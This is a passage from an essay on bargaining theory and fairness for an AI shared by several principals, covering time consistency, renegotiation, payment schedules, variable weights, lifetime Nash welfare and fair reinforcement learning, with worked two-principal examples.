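Hoof (2020), in *On a class of linear-state differential games*, distinguishes two properties of a long-term agreement. The agreement is subgame individually rational if nobody would ever do better by breaking it off. It is time consistent if renegotiating it later would produce the same agreement.

The 60 per cent plan is subgame individually rational: A has no reason to leave in period two, because the plan gives A 0.772 and A could get only 0.5 elsewhere. But the plan isn't time consistent, because a new Nash bargain would give A 0.843, so A has a reason to reopen the terms.

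Other authors define time-consistency differently. Marín-Solano (2022), in *Dynamic Bargaining and Time-Consistency*, calls a cooperative agreement time-consistent if everyone still prefers it to non-cooperation at each point along the planned path, and "agreeable" if this also holds after departures from the path. The 60 per cent plan is time-consistent by the first definition. Principals who read that a bargaining procedure is time-consistent should therefore check whether it prevents them from reopening the agreement or only from leaving it.

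### Haurie's finding

The problem has long been known in the theory of differential games, where players act continuously and their actions gradually change a shared state, such as the size of a fish stock. Haurie (1976), in *A note on nonzero-sum differential games with bargaining solution*, found that the Nash solution, applied directly to such games, is not dynamically consistent. As the state changes, what each player could get alone also changes, so the initial bargain no longer matches the players' bargaining positions.

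Petrosyan and Yeung's *Pareto-optimal Nash Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Non-transferable Utility* describes a more serious failure, in which a player who gained from the agreement at the start would later do better alone. This happens in the two-period example if A's option is worth 0.9. The Nash plan made at the start then gives A 0.829 in each period, so A leaves in period two unless something holds it to the agreement.

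Hoof proves, however, that in a class of linear-state games, any bargain that is individually rational at the start stays so and survives renegotiation, provided the players restrict themselves to constant strategies. In these games the current state adds the same amount to a player's payoff with or without an agreement, so the gains from agreeing don't change as the state does. This condition will rarely hold for a shared AI, because its principals' alternatives can improve or disappear for reasons unrelated to how they use it.

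### Payment schedules

One repair keeps the efficient plan and changes when the players receive their payoffs. Petrosyan and Yeung give a formula for a "payoff distribution procedure". At each moment, a player receives

an equal instalment of its total gain from cooperating + the amount by which the value of its outside position has just fallen

Each player's payments add up to what it would have received under the plan. The remaining payments are always worth at least as much as leaving, because they equal what the player would get by leaving at that point plus the unpaid instalments.

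In the two-period example, A's total is 1.545, which is 1.045 more than its outside option of 0.5. Splitting that gain equally gives 0.522 per period. The outside option keeps its full value during period one and is used up in period two, so A should receive 0.522 in period one and 1.022 in period two. The machine instead gives A 0.772 in each period, which is 0.25 too much in period one and 0.25 too little in period two.

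This also prevents A from reopening the terms, if A forfeits the deposit by breaking off. In period two, A's gain from agreeing is x + 0.25 − 0.5, so a new Nash bargain maximises

(x − 0.25) × √(1 − x²)

Apart from a constant factor, this is the expression they maximised at the start, so A's share remains 60 per cent. If A can take the deposit with it when it leaves, the deposit has no effect on the bargain and A's share rises to 71 per cent.

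Petrosyan and Yeung also show that, under a continuity condition, the schedule makes cooperation an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by deviating.

The repair requires a payoff that somebody can hold back and hand over later. Companies can deposit money, if a third party will keep it safe. But computing time left unused one month can't be saved for the next, and a state that values an AI for its military intelligence may have nothing comparable to deposit. A principal whose outside position improves quickly may also have to contribute more than it receives at first, which not every principal can do.

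### Variable weights

When players can't make payments, the AI can vary the weights instead. *Subgame consistent cooperative solution for NTU dynamic games via variable weights* (Yeung and Petrosyan, 2015) proposes choosing new weights at every stage so that the principle the players adopted at the start, such as the Nash solution, still holds. A companion paper, *On Subgame Consistent Solution for NTU Cooperative Stochastic Dynamic Games*, extends the method to games with random events.

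The AI calculates the weights backwards, starting with the last stage. It finds the weights that satisfy the principle in that stage, takes the resulting payoffs as given, and does the same for the stage before, until it reaches the first stage.

In the two-period example, assume that a breakdown at any point ends cooperation for good. The Nash solution gives A 71 per cent in period two, as before. In period one, A's total gain from agreeing is x + 0.843 − 0.5 and B's is √(1 − x²) + 0.538. Their product is largest at x = 0.743, which gives A 55 per cent of the machine. A's weight is 1.11 times B's in period one and 1.57 times B's in period two.

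Yeung and Petrosyan acknowledge that constant weights are fully efficient, while a plan with changing weights is efficient only among plans that satisfy the chosen principle at every stage. In this example, changing weights give A a total of 1.586 and B 1.207. A constant share could give A the same total and B 1.218.

They accept the loss because constant weights may not keep both principals in the agreement. Suppose A could get 0.9 by leaving in period two, and B could get 0.9 in period one by refusing at the start. To keep A in period two, constant weights must give A at least 81 per cent of the machine in both periods. B's total is then at most 0.872, so B does better by refusing. If the weights can change between periods, an even split in period one followed by 81 per cent for A in period two keeps both principals in and gives B a total of 1.143.

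### Disagreement that lasts only a moment

The 55 per cent figure depends on the threat that a breakdown in period one would end the arrangement permanently. Marín-Solano points out that this threat is not credible if the players can negotiate again afterwards, as they often can in practice.

*Recursive Nash bargaining over a productive asset* (Sorger, 2006) introduced a version of the Nash solution for players who keep bargaining. *A time consistent dynamic bargaining procedure in differential games with heterogeneous discounting* (Castañer, Marín Solano and Ribas Marí, 2021) extended it to continuous time and to players with different time preferences. If talks fail, the players act separately for a very short time and then negotiate again, so each can threaten only a brief interruption.

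With two discrete periods, the principals lose only period one if bargaining breaks down in that period, because they will reach the same bargain in period two either way. A's future option therefore gives A no advantage in period one, and they split the machine evenly. Bargaining over each period separately produces the same plan.

| Procedure | A's share, period one | A's share, period two | A's total | B's total |
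|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Nash agreement, kept | 60% | 60% | 1.545 | 1.270 |
| One Nash agreement, reopened without warning | 60% | 71% | 1.615 | 1.173 |
| Variable weights, permanent breakdown | 55% | 71% | 1.586 | 1.207 |
| Recursive bargaining, brief breakdown | 50% | 71% | 1.550 | 1.245 |

The AI abandons its plan only in the second row. In the last two rows, it anticipates the new bargain and follows its plan, with some loss of efficiency. Compared with keeping the agreement, every procedure that re-derives the weights in period two is better for A and worse for B.

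Marín-Solano notes that recursive bargaining also doesn't guarantee that a player will do at least as well as if it had stopped cooperating permanently. For example, suppose A has no outside option in period two, but another provider offers A a contract worth 0.8 in each period if A leaves for good at the start. A would get nothing from a brief breakdown, so recursive bargaining splits the machine evenly in both periods. A gets 1.414 in total, less than the 1.6 it would have got by leaving. An AI that uses this method would therefore need to check separately that no principal has a better long-term alternative.

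### Bargaining in stages

Principals can also avoid some contradictions by choosing a different bargaining solution. Kalai considered parties who first settle a small problem and then use the result as the disagreement point for a larger one. His step-by-step condition requires them to reach the same outcome they would have reached by bargaining over the larger problem at once, whichever smaller problem they settled first.

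The proportional solutions are the ones that meet this condition together with some standard requirements. A proportional solution starts from the disagreement point and raises the parties' utilities in a fixed ratio until it reaches the frontier. The egalitarian solution has a ratio of one to one. Stopping at a smaller frontier along the way doesn't change the outcome, because the next stage continues in the same direction.

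The example in which computing becomes twice as useful to A shows the difference from the Nash solution. In the staged version, A and B first agree on (0.707, 0.707), then learn of the doubling and bargain again from that point.

| Solution | One bargain after the doubling | Two bargains, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.894, 0.894 | 0.894, 0.894 |
| Nash | 1.41, 0.71 | 1.10, 0.84 |

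(Utilities for A, then B.)

Under the egalitarian solution, A gets a fifth of the machine whether the parties bargain once or twice. Under the Nash solution, A gets half the machine in a single bargain but only 30 per cent in two, because the first agreement guarantees B a utility of 0.707 and the second divides only the improvement on the first.

More stages widen the gap. *Bargaining with an agenda* (O'Neill, Samet and colleagues, 2004) studies parties who bargain continuously as new possibilities open up, with each agreement serving as the starting point for the next. If computing gradually becomes twice as useful to A and the principals apply the Nash solution at every tiny step, the paper's formula gives utilities of 1.00 for A and 0.87 for B, with A getting only a quarter of the machine. A would therefore want to wait and negotiate once, while B would want as many reviews as possible.

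In practice, Kalai's result requires the first agreement to guarantee each principal a level of utility. If the agreement guarantees each principal half the machine instead, A's utility rises to 1.41 as soon as computing becomes more useful. The resulting outcome is already efficient, so even the egalitarian solution has no further improvement to divide.

The early stage must also leave the later options open, and it does not when the principals use the machine between bargains. In the two-period example with an outside option of 0.5, a single egalitarian agreement gives A 67 per cent of the machine throughout, and the principals' totals are 1.642 and 1.142. Bargaining separately in each period gives A 50 per cent and then 83 per cent, and the totals are 1.619 and 1.119. The principals gain equally under both arrangements, but they gain less when they bargain separately, because they can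 no longer change how they divided the machine in period one.

Proportional solutions have another advantage when the principals know that the AI may soon gain new abilities but worry that talks will collapse before they find out whether it does. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, shows that, under some weak conditions, only proportional solutions always let the principals agree on better fallback terms for the meantime without affecting the final bargain. The principals don't have to agree on how likely the new abilities are. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, better fallback terms can change the final bargain, so a principal may refuse protection that would otherwise benefit everyone.

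A later paper, *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism*, shows that only two solutions satisfy both a weaker form of Kalai's condition and several standard axioms. One is the egalitarian solution, and the other maximises the sum of utilities among outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point.

### The price is a common unit

The egalitarian solution can be consistent across stages only if the principals measure utility in the same units throughout. Suppose that after the doubling, A rescales its utility so that the whole machine is again worth 1. A's preferences have not changed, but an egalitarian bargain from the beginning would now give A half the machine instead of a fifth. The tariff example from Kıbrıs showed the same dependence on units.

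The principals therefore have to fix something at deployment even if they don't fix the weights. Under a proportional solution, they fix the units and the ratio in which they will share gains. Dollars may be good enough units for two companies that care mainly about profit. Two states that want an AI for security and for public health have no obvious common unit, and may find it as hard to agree on one as to agree on weights.

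The stepwise method that O'Neill and colleagues study doesn't need comparable units. At each step, it divides the gains according to the exchange rate on the current frontier, and the agreements are the same on any scale that preserves the order of each party's preferences. If the principals stop and restart from any agreement on the path, they continue along the same path. This consistency is weaker than Kalai's condition, which applies to any sequence of stages, because it holds only for a given agenda, meaning the sequence in which new possibilities become available. Principals who can't agree on units can still get some consistency by agreeing on an agenda, but they may disagree about that too.

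### Foreseen and unforeseen changes

Supporters of re-derivation can reply that changing a plan when circumstances change is not wrong. For example, people who plan to take an umbrella but leave it at home because the day turns out sunny have not contradicted themselves.

The reply doesn't work for the two-period example, because A's option was part of the original calculation and the principals learned nothing between the two periods. It also doesn't work for a foreseen risk. If the principals know that A has an even chance of getting an outside offer, they can decide at the start what the AI will do in each case and compensate whoever takes on the risk. The offer's arrival then determines which part of the plan to follow, but it isn't a reason to replace the plan.

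The reply is much stronger if the change was unforeseen. Suppose A and B expect no outside options and agree to split the machine evenly for two periods. In period two, A gets an outside offer worth 0.5, and the AI recalculates the weights. A's share rises from 50 to 71 per cent, and the two-period totals are 1.550 for A and 1.245 for B, the same as when the principals foresaw the offer and bargained over each period separately.

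The numbers are the same, but the criticism no longer applies. A constant share of 60 per cent would still have been better for B and no worse for A, but nobody had a reason to propose it. A wasn't compensated earlier for the option, so the new bargain doesn't compensate A twice. The even split for period two was planned for the case where A had no offer, and A did have one. B can still object that it's unfair to take away a fifth of the machine because of A's offer, but the AI hasn't been inconsistent.

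Some events fall between these cases because the principals foresee them only in outline. For example, they may expect the AI to produce new evidence without knowing what it will show. *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement* (Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo, 2021) analyses this situation for experts who share goals but hold different beliefs. One of its examples is the debate over whether capital punishment deters murder, where equally plausible statistical models imply anything from 20 lives saved per execution to 60 lost.

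In their model, the experts can agree in advance on how they will respond to each possible dataset, or wait for the data and then apply the Nash solution. Waiting can leave all of them worse off, in every possible state of the world, than another rule would have.

The loss comes from reacting too little to evidence. A Nash bargain makes the group act like a single planner whose belief is a weighted average of the experts' beliefs. An expert who expects little from a treatment also expects a small gain from the agreement, and so gets a large weight. If the experts bargain again after each possible dataset, these weights change with the data, and in the two-state version of the model the sceptics' weights weaken the group's response. A rule that responded more strongly to both good and bad news would do better in either state. An agreement made in advance avoids this problem because it fixes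 one average belief and then updates it in the ordinary way.

Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo nevertheless consider it more natural in many settings to bargain after the data arrive. To settle everything in advance, the experts would need a plan for every conceivable dataset and would have to reject every later attempt to renegotiate. Rachmilevitch similarly notes that contracts specifying terms for each possible event can be complicated and costly to write.

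Still, principals can plan for a type of event without knowing the details. The AI needs to know what A's outside offer is worth, not which provider makes it. A formula that covers every offer between 0 and 1 is much shorter than a list of possible providers. Researchers similarly use pre-analysis plans to write down how they will analyse data before they see it, without having to predict the results. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo cite these plans as a working example of advance commitment.

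A sensible arrangement would therefore keep the original plan for the types of event it covers and allow the weights to be re-derived for anything else. The principals will sometimes disagree about which events the plan covers. If A received an outside offer, A would want to call it unforeseen, while B would want to say the plan already allowed for it. They can make this dispute easier to settle by recording, along with the weights, the disagreement point and feasible set they assumed for each period and the risks they included. If the record shows that A accepted 60 per cent of the machine in period one because of an option it would gain in period two, A can't plausibly ask to be compensated again when the option arrives.

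## Can a rule be both fair and consistent over time?

Consistency doesn't guarantee fairness, since an AI that gives A 99 per cent of the machine in every period never contradicts itself. Some principals will also want the AI to limit inequality between them. It can do this and still keep to its plans if it counts what each principal has already received. The proofs that fairness and consistency conflict assume that the AI ignores some part of the past.

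### A head start

Suppose A and B share the machine for two periods, and neither has an outside option. In period one the machine can run only A's software, so A gets a utility of 0.5 and B gets nothing. In period two it works for both, and their utilities are √s and √(1 − s) as before. Both principals know all this from the start.

An AI that solves a fresh Nash problem in period two ignores period one and splits the machine evenly. An AI that applies the Nash solution to each principal's total over both periods maximises

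(0.5 + x) × √(1 − x²)

where x is A's utility in period two. This gives x = 0.593, or 35 per cent of the machine. When A had an outside option of 0.5, the first factor was x − 0.5, so a past benefit counts against A just as an outside option counts in A's favour.

| Rule for period two | A's share | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh Nash problem, or equal fixed weights | 50% | 1.207 | 0.707 |
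| Nash solution for the totals | 35% | 1.093 | 0.805 |
| Equal totals | 17% | 0.911 | 0.911 |

The last two rules are consistent because in period two the AI maximises the same expression as it did at the start, including the same 0.5, and reaches the same answer. Equal fixed weights are also consistent, but they do not compensate for B's bad start. Only the fresh Nash problem is inconsistent, because principals who applied the Nash solution to the whole plan at the start would have chosen 35 per cent.

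### What an AI can do if it ignores the past

Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, shows that a planner who ignores the past, respects unanimous preferences and is time-consistent must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. These conditions also require each person's utility to be a sum of separate amounts for each period.

The head start shows why. Under the Nash solution for the totals, the AI's exchange rate between the principals' utilities depends on how much utility each has already received. An AI that ignores the past can't adjust the rate, so it can keep to its plans only if the rate is fixed. A fixed rate means that the AI maximizes a weighted sum of the utilities, as in Myerson's first theorem.

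The weights may still change with the date if principals discount the future differently, as in Millner and Heal's rule, but they can't depend on what anyone has received. Zuber adds that real preferences are unlikely to meet the conditions. For example, a company that needs an uninterrupted year of computing doesn't value each month separately.

### Miyagishima's proof

*Time-consistent fair social choice* (Miyagishima, 2023) begins with two people of the same age. Al was born rich and wasted his money, while Bill was born poor and saved. Al is now poorer than Bill. Should a planner take from Bill to help Al?

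Suppose that two people have the same preferences and that, from now on, one will receive a constant amount and the other will receive nothing. Under the principle of Transfer to the Worst-Off, a transfer from the first person to the second is an improvement, whatever happened earlier, as long as the giver remains the better off of the two.

Miyagishima proves that no planner can follow this principle, respect the Pareto principle and be time-consistent at the same time. The proof compares four plans for two people, here A and B. Their utility in each period equals the amount they receive, and both have a discount factor of one half.

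| Plan | First period | Every later period | Lifetime utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 20 | 10, 0 | 10, 20 |
| 2 | 0, 20 | 8, 2 | 8, 22 |
| 3 | 8, 8 | 2, 12 | 10, 20 |
| 4 | 8, 8 | 0, 14 | 8, 22 |

(Amounts for A, then B.)

- Once the first period is over, plan 1 leaves B with nothing. Plan 2 transfers 2 per period from A to B, so the planner must prefer it.
- Plans 1 and 2 have the same first period. By time consistency, the planner must already prefer plan 2 at the start.
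- Plans 1 and 3 give both people the same lifetime utilities, and so do plans 2 and 4. By the Pareto principle, the planner is indifferent within each pair and must therefore prefer plan 4 to plan 3.
- Plans 3 and 4 also have the same first period, so the planner must still prefer plan 4 when that period is over. But plan 4 then leaves A with nothing, and plan 3 transfers 2 per period from B to A. By the transfer principle, the planner must prefer plan 3, which is a contradiction.

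The conflict arises because the transfer principle treats B's poverty in plan 1 and A's poverty in plan 4 alike, although B has already had 20 and A only 8. It doesn't come from differences in taste or patience, since the two people have identical preferences.

### Counting from the start

Miyagishima keeps the Pareto principle and time consistency but replaces the transfer principle with a rule that covers each person's whole life. For each person, the planner finds the constant amount per period, counted from the beginning, that would be as good for them as what they have received and will receive. The planner then chooses the plan that makes the smallest of these amounts as large as possible.

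In plan 1, A's lifetime utility of 10 is as good as a steady 5 per period, and B's 20 is as good as a steady 10. In plan 2, the steady equivalents are 4 for A and 11 for B. The planner therefore prefers plan 1 to plan 2. Plans 3 and 4 give the same lifetime utilities as plans 1 and 2, so the planner also prefers plan 3 to plan 4. Both choices favour A, who is worse off over a lifetime, and the contradiction disappears.

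Miyagishima proves that this is the only rule that satisfies the Pareto principle, time consistency, a continuity condition and a strong form of equity. The equity condition applies to plans that give everyone a constant amount from the start. Under this condition, any narrowing of the gap between two people is acceptable, even if the richer one loses a great deal and the poorer one gains very little, and few companies would agree to that for a shared AI.

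Milder rules are also consistent over time. Miyagishima derives the strong condition from a weaker one by adding an axiom that the ranking of constant plans must not depend on people's preferences. Without that axiom, a planner can add up a concave function of each person's lifetime utility. The logarithm is one such function, and maximizing the sum of logarithms also maximizes the product of the utilities, so the Nash solution applied to lifetime totals is one of these milder rules.

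### Why a group might look back

Economists usually treat the past as irrelevant to present decisions. It's irrational to finish a bad film because of what the ticket cost, and it can seem just as irrational for an AI to care who had the machine last year.

Hayashi (2011), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, argues that this advice suits individuals but not groups. He uses the fable in which the ant saves food in summer while the grasshopper eats all of its own. Like the time-invariant planner in Millner and Heal's twins story, a planner who ignores the past would split the ant's savings equally in winter. The grasshopper would then get more over the two seasons, which no one would have called fair at the start.

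Hayashi doesn't think it is enough to reply that the grasshopper must starve because everyone agreed to the plan in summer. The planner should be able to justify the decision afresh in winter, using the same form of reasoning as before, with weights that reflect what has happened. When everyone has the same discount factor, his axioms leave two possibilities. One is a weighted sum with constant weights, which ignores the past. In the other, each person's weight is proportional to

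starting weight × e^(−λ × past utility)

where λ measures the planner's aversion to inequality. These weights multiply a concave function of future utility, so the planner also cares about how future benefits are distributed. In the head-start example, with equal starting weights and λ = 1, A's weight falls to 61 per cent of B's, and A gets about 36 per cent of the machine in period two. This is almost the same as under the Nash solution for the totals.

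Equal treatment at the start therefore requires unequal treatment later. Someone who joined A's company in period two and saw only the current split would think the AI was biased towards B. Hayashi accepts this consequence. A rule that ignores the principals' identities can apply at the start, but not again once their histories differ.

### When luck decides who gets ahead

Now suppose a fair coin decides whose software the machine can run in period one. The winner gets 0.5 and the loser gets nothing, and they share the machine in period two as before.

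| Rule for period two | Winner's total | Loser's total | Expected total before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 1.207 | 0.707 | 0.957 |
| Nash solution for the actual totals | 1.093 | 0.805 | 0.949 |
| Equal totals | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.911 |

Before the toss, both principals prefer the even split, which does not compensate the loser. An AI that compensates the loser follows a plan that both expected to be worse.

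Bommier and Zuber (2009), in *The Pareto Principle of Optimal Inequality*, show that this is a general problem. They compare two planners, A and B, who both respect unanimous preferences, are time-consistent and ignore what might have happened but didn't. A is at least as averse to inequality as B if B accepts a more unequal option whenever A does. Their theorem covers several models of choice under uncertainty. In the simplest, two planners who can be compared in this way must rank all options identically, so neither can be more averse to inequality than the other.

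The proof uses lotteries. Suppose the first planner prefers option x to option y, and x is better for B and worse for A. Each option has a lottery that carries it out with the same small probability and otherwise leads to the same outcome, in which B is far ahead. The lottery with x is the more unequal of the two. The first planner still prefers it because the lotteries are otherwise identical, so the second planner must prefer it too. Removing the shared outcome doesn't change that preference, so the second planner must also prefer x to y. The same reasoning works for every pair of options, with A and B swapped where necessary.

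The proof requires that either principal could end up ahead. If A will be better off than B whatever the AI does, the principals can express a stronger aversion to inequality by giving B a larger weight. If either might fall behind, fixed weights can't do this, because a larger weight for B also helps B when B is ahead.

Bommier and Zuber conclude that a planner must either give up further concern for inequality or override choices people make for themselves under uncertainty. They note that the result fails if unrealised prospects matter. Hayashi's rule counts them, lowering the weight of someone who would have done well had events gone differently. He illustrates this with the economist Mark Machina's version of Diamond's coin toss, in which a mother tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat. When the child who loses asks for another toss, she tells him he has had his chance.

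An AI that reasons like the mother splits the machine evenly in period two, because the loser had an equal chance of the head start. This is fair in terms of chances but leaves the principals' totals at 1.207 and 0.707. The principals have to decide at deployment whether the AI should equalise chances or results.

### Two versions of lifetime Nash welfare

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an AI learns from rewards, have built systems that keep a separate reward for each principal and maximise the product of the totals. They use zero reward as the disagreement point. Two versions of this objective differ in how they handle luck.

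In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan (2023) maximise the product of the principals' expected totals. They prove that this is the only measure, apart from rescalings that don't affect the ranking, that meets four conditions, including Pareto-optimality and equal treatment of the principals. Maximising the product also guarantees each of n principals at least 1/n of what they would get under a policy that maximised the smallest expected total. In the coin example, the product supports the even split. The AI must then keep the weights implied by the original calculation, because recalculating the product after the toss would lead it to compensate the loser.

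Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, instead maximise the expected value of the resulting Nash welfare, which is the nth root of the product of the n users' rewards. Their example compares a policy that gives 1 to one of two users at random with a policy that gives both slightly less than 0.5 for certain. The random policy always leaves one user with nothing, so its Nash welfare is always 0. Their measure therefore favours the second policy, even though both users have a slightly higher expected reward under the first.

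In the second version, the AI needs a record of past benefits to act well. Fan and colleagues describe a task with n users in which one user, chosen at random, first receives a benefit of 1. The AI then chooses one user to leave out and gives 1 to each of the others. If it has a record of who benefited first, it leaves that user out, everyone ends up with 1, and the Nash welfare is 1. An AI with a stationary policy, the kind that Bahmani and colleagues call memoryless, has to guess. It guesses correctly one time in n, and otherwise one user gets nothing and the Nash welfare is 0. Its expected Nash welfare is therefore 1/n, which with ten users is 90 per cent below the achievable level.

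### The cost of keeping an account

Fan and colleagues also proved that their objective is hard to compute. One special case is dividing indivisible items among several people, where the items arrive one at a time and the AI chooses who gets each one. Computer scientists already knew that maximising Nash welfare in this problem is APX-hard, meaning that no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best answer in every case unless P = NP. The difficulty remains even when nothing is random.

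The product of expected totals is easier to maximize. Mandal and Gan show how to compute the best policy when the AI already knows how its actions affect the world. If the AI has to learn those effects, the shortfall it can accumulate while learning grows exponentially with the number of principals. Part of that growth occurs because multiplying more totals can produce a much larger number.

Fan and colleagues responded to the hardness result with an approximate method. Their AI keeps a running total of each user's rewards, adds the rewards it expects from each possible action, and picks the action whose new totals have the highest Nash welfare. In a test with a simulated taxi that served several routes, it achieved higher Nash welfare than the alternatives, including the best fixed weights they could find. The fixed-weight taxi made the most deliveries overall but neglected the harder routes,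 and no choice of weights made it serve every route. A simpler method, which served each route in turn for 227 steps, did almost as well as Fan's. In a second test, where resources appeared at random, taking turns did less well because the AI ignored useful ones nearby.

Later research has focused on what the AI should remember and for how long. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Remembering to Be Fair* that people often judge fairness during a process as well as at its end. If the AI equalises the totals, the head start fails the test after period one, when B has nothing, but passes it after period two, when B has as much as A. Principals who expect regular reviews would need to say which test applies.

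*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses welfare measures that can rank principals by their totals and give the most weight to whoever has least. It shows that the best action in the same situation can change when the totals do. The remedy is to make the totals part of the situation and reward each action by how much it raises the welfare measure. These increases add up to the change in welfare over the whole run, so the AI has a single reward to maximize and standard planning methods apply.

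The drawback is the number of situations the AI has to consider. If each principal gets either 0 or 1 at each of 100 steps, two principals can have 10,201 pairs of totals, and five can have more than ten billion combinations. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving older benefits less weight in the totals to make the problem more manageable. For example, if the AI multiplies each total by 0.9 before adding a new reward between 0 and 1, the total never exceeds 10, however long the AI runs.

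Letting A's head start fade gives up some consistency, much as Pitis's fading rule does. If half of it has faded by period two, A gets 42 per cent of the machine instead of the planned 35. A would then benefit from any delay in settling the account.

Another recent approach lets people choose among fair policies after training. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a single network to cover many possible preference weights, applying a fairness measure to each. One version also takes accumulated rewards into account, so the AI can correct earlier imbalances. This would make it easy to change a shared AI's weights, but the principals would still have to agree on which policy to use.

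### Past benefits and present hardship

Miyagishima's plan 1 shows the most troubling feature of lifetime accounting. B gets 20 in the first period and nothing after that, while A gets 10 every period. The lifetime rule ranks this above giving B 2.

Miyagishima agrees that leaving people in severe poverty is too harsh, even if they were imprudent, but replies that the lifetime rule often helps them. If B had received 6 in the first period instead of 20, the steady equivalents would be 5 for A and 3 for B without the transfer, and 4 each with it. The rule would then support the transfer, even though B had received more than A in the past. But the rule rejects the transfer if B's past benefit is large enough, which in this example means above 8.

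The appeal to responsibility is also weaker for a shared AI than for Al and Bill. Al chose to waste his money, but in the head-start example, A got more in period one because of a software problem, and nobody asked whether it wanted its benefits early. There is still a case for evening out the totals, but not for blaming A if it later runs short. The same is true if a new government has taken office since the early benefits arrived.

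A guaranteed minimum would address the hardship directly. Suppose the AI must give each principal at least 2 in every later period. It then chooses plan 2 over plan 1, and plan 3 over plan 4. The rule is consistent if the minimum applies from the start, but it violates the Pareto principle. Both principals are indifferent between plans 1 and 3, yet the AI can carry out only plan 3. A principal that badly needs computing now might prefer to give up its later minimum. Despite these drawbacks, the minimum seems justified for a hospital that can't operate without the system, but less so for a company that uses it for occasional analysis.

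### Measuring what each principal has received

Keeping an account of past benefits also requires measuring them. The AI can log how many hours of computing A used, but not how much they were worth to A. In the head-start example, if A convinces the AI that its early access was worth 0.25 instead of 0.5, A's share in period two rises from 35 to 42 per cent. Every principal therefore has a reason to understate what it has already gained.

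The choice of units doesn't affect which outcome has the highest Nash product. Fan and colleagues tested this with an AI that collected gold, gems and swords. When they increased the reward for swords to 50, an AI with fixed weights switched to collecting swords and ignored gems, while the Nash version kept roughly the same balance. But the choice of zero does matter, so the principals need to agree on what counts as no benefit and when to start counting. If the AI replaces an older system that mainly served A, B will want to count the benefits from those years too.

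Miyagishima's steady equivalents require less information about utility. Under the Nash solution for the totals, A's two periods are worth as much to A as a steady 30 per cent of the machine, and B's are worth as much to B as a steady 16 per cent. The AI can calculate these figures if it knows only how each principal compares different amounts of computing at different times. The principals must still accept that an equal steady share means equal treatment. That is plausible for two similar companies, but harder to defend if one needs far more computing than the other to do the same work.

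## What do principals do before a renegotiation?

A principal that expects new weights can misstate its past gains, and it can also change the circumstances that the bargaining rule will measure.

Suppose A and B split the machine evenly, and the AI will soon recalculate the weights from the Nash solution. Before it does, A can pay another provider to hold open an offer worth 0.5 to A. If the offer counts as A's disagreement point, A's utility rises from 0.707 to 0.843. A will therefore pay for the offer if it costs less than 0.136 in utility, even though A never intends to accept it.

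B can do the same. If both have an offer, the disagreement point is (0.5, 0.5), the problem is symmetric again and the split stays even. With a cost of 0.1, the results are:

| | B doesn't pay | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't pay | 0.707, 0.707 | 0.538, 0.743 |
| A pays | 0.743, 0.538 | 0.607, 0.607 |

(Utilities for A, then B, after the cost of any offer.)

Each principal does better by paying, whatever the other does, so both pay and both lose 0.1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The loss is about six times the loss in the coin-toss example, where renegotiation made the principals' utilities less predictable but nobody spent anything on it.

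If an offer costs between 0.136 and 0.169, whether a principal buys one depends on what it expects the other to do. Neither wants to buy first, but a principal that is the only one without an offer loses 0.169, so each will buy if it expects the other to. In that range, letting A and B check on each other could be enough to stop the spending. Below 0.136 it wouldn't be, because each would buy an offer even if it knew the other had none.

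### How much each rule pays for a threat

The reward for an outside offer depends on the bargaining rule. One rule that gives threats little influence is the equal sacrifice solution, the efficient outcome at which both principals fall short of their best possible result by the same amount:

m_A − u_A = m_B − u_B

Here m_A is again the most utility A can get while B gets at least its disagreement utility. Like the egalitarian solution, this one requires the principals to agree on units.

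| Rule | A's utility with an offer of 0.5 | A's gain | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sacrifice | 0.771 | 0.064 | 0.070 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.826 | 0.119 | 0.143 |
| Nash | 0.843 | 0.136 | 0.169 |
| Egalitarian | 0.911 | 0.204 | 0.296 |

If an offer costs 0.1, equal sacrifice is the only one of these rules under which neither principal buys one. Both keep their 0.707.

Under equal sacrifice, A's offer helps A only indirectly, by reducing what B has to sacrifice. B must now leave A at least 0.5, so B's best possible result falls from 1 to 0.866, while A's remains 1. Under the egalitarian solution, A starts 0.5 ahead and the two then gain equally. So the egalitarian solution, which does best at keeping staged bargains consistent, also rewards threats the most.

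### Guns and butter

*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) studies this incentive in a model where arming also uses up productive resources. Two parties claim the same piece of land. Each also has secure land of its own and human capital, which it can turn into guns or labour. Labour and land together produce "butter", the only thing either party wants.

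The parties first choose how many guns to have. They can then fight over the disputed land or divide it. If they fight, the winner takes all the land, and having more guns improves a party's chance of winning. Land has diminishing returns, so both prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble with the same average. Both therefore always gain from settling, and they arm only to get better terms. Anbarci and colleagues note that the guns could equally represent legal costs and the fight a trial.

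The paper compares equal sacrifice, Kalai–Smorodinsky and the egalitarian solution, which it calls "split-the-surplus". Identical parties divide the disputed land equally under all three rules, but they arm most under split-the-surplus and least under equal sacrifice. Because arming is wasteful, both are best off under equal sacrifice and worst off under split-the-surplus.

The difference comes from who loses when a party builds a gun. Under split-the-surplus, a gun shrinks the surplus for both parties, but the builder gets the whole benefit of a stronger claim. Under equal sacrifice, building a gun lowers the builder's own best possible result, since it leaves less labour, and the builder benefits only through the gun's effect on the other side's best result. The incentive under Kalai–Smorodinsky is a weighted average of the incentives under the other two rules.

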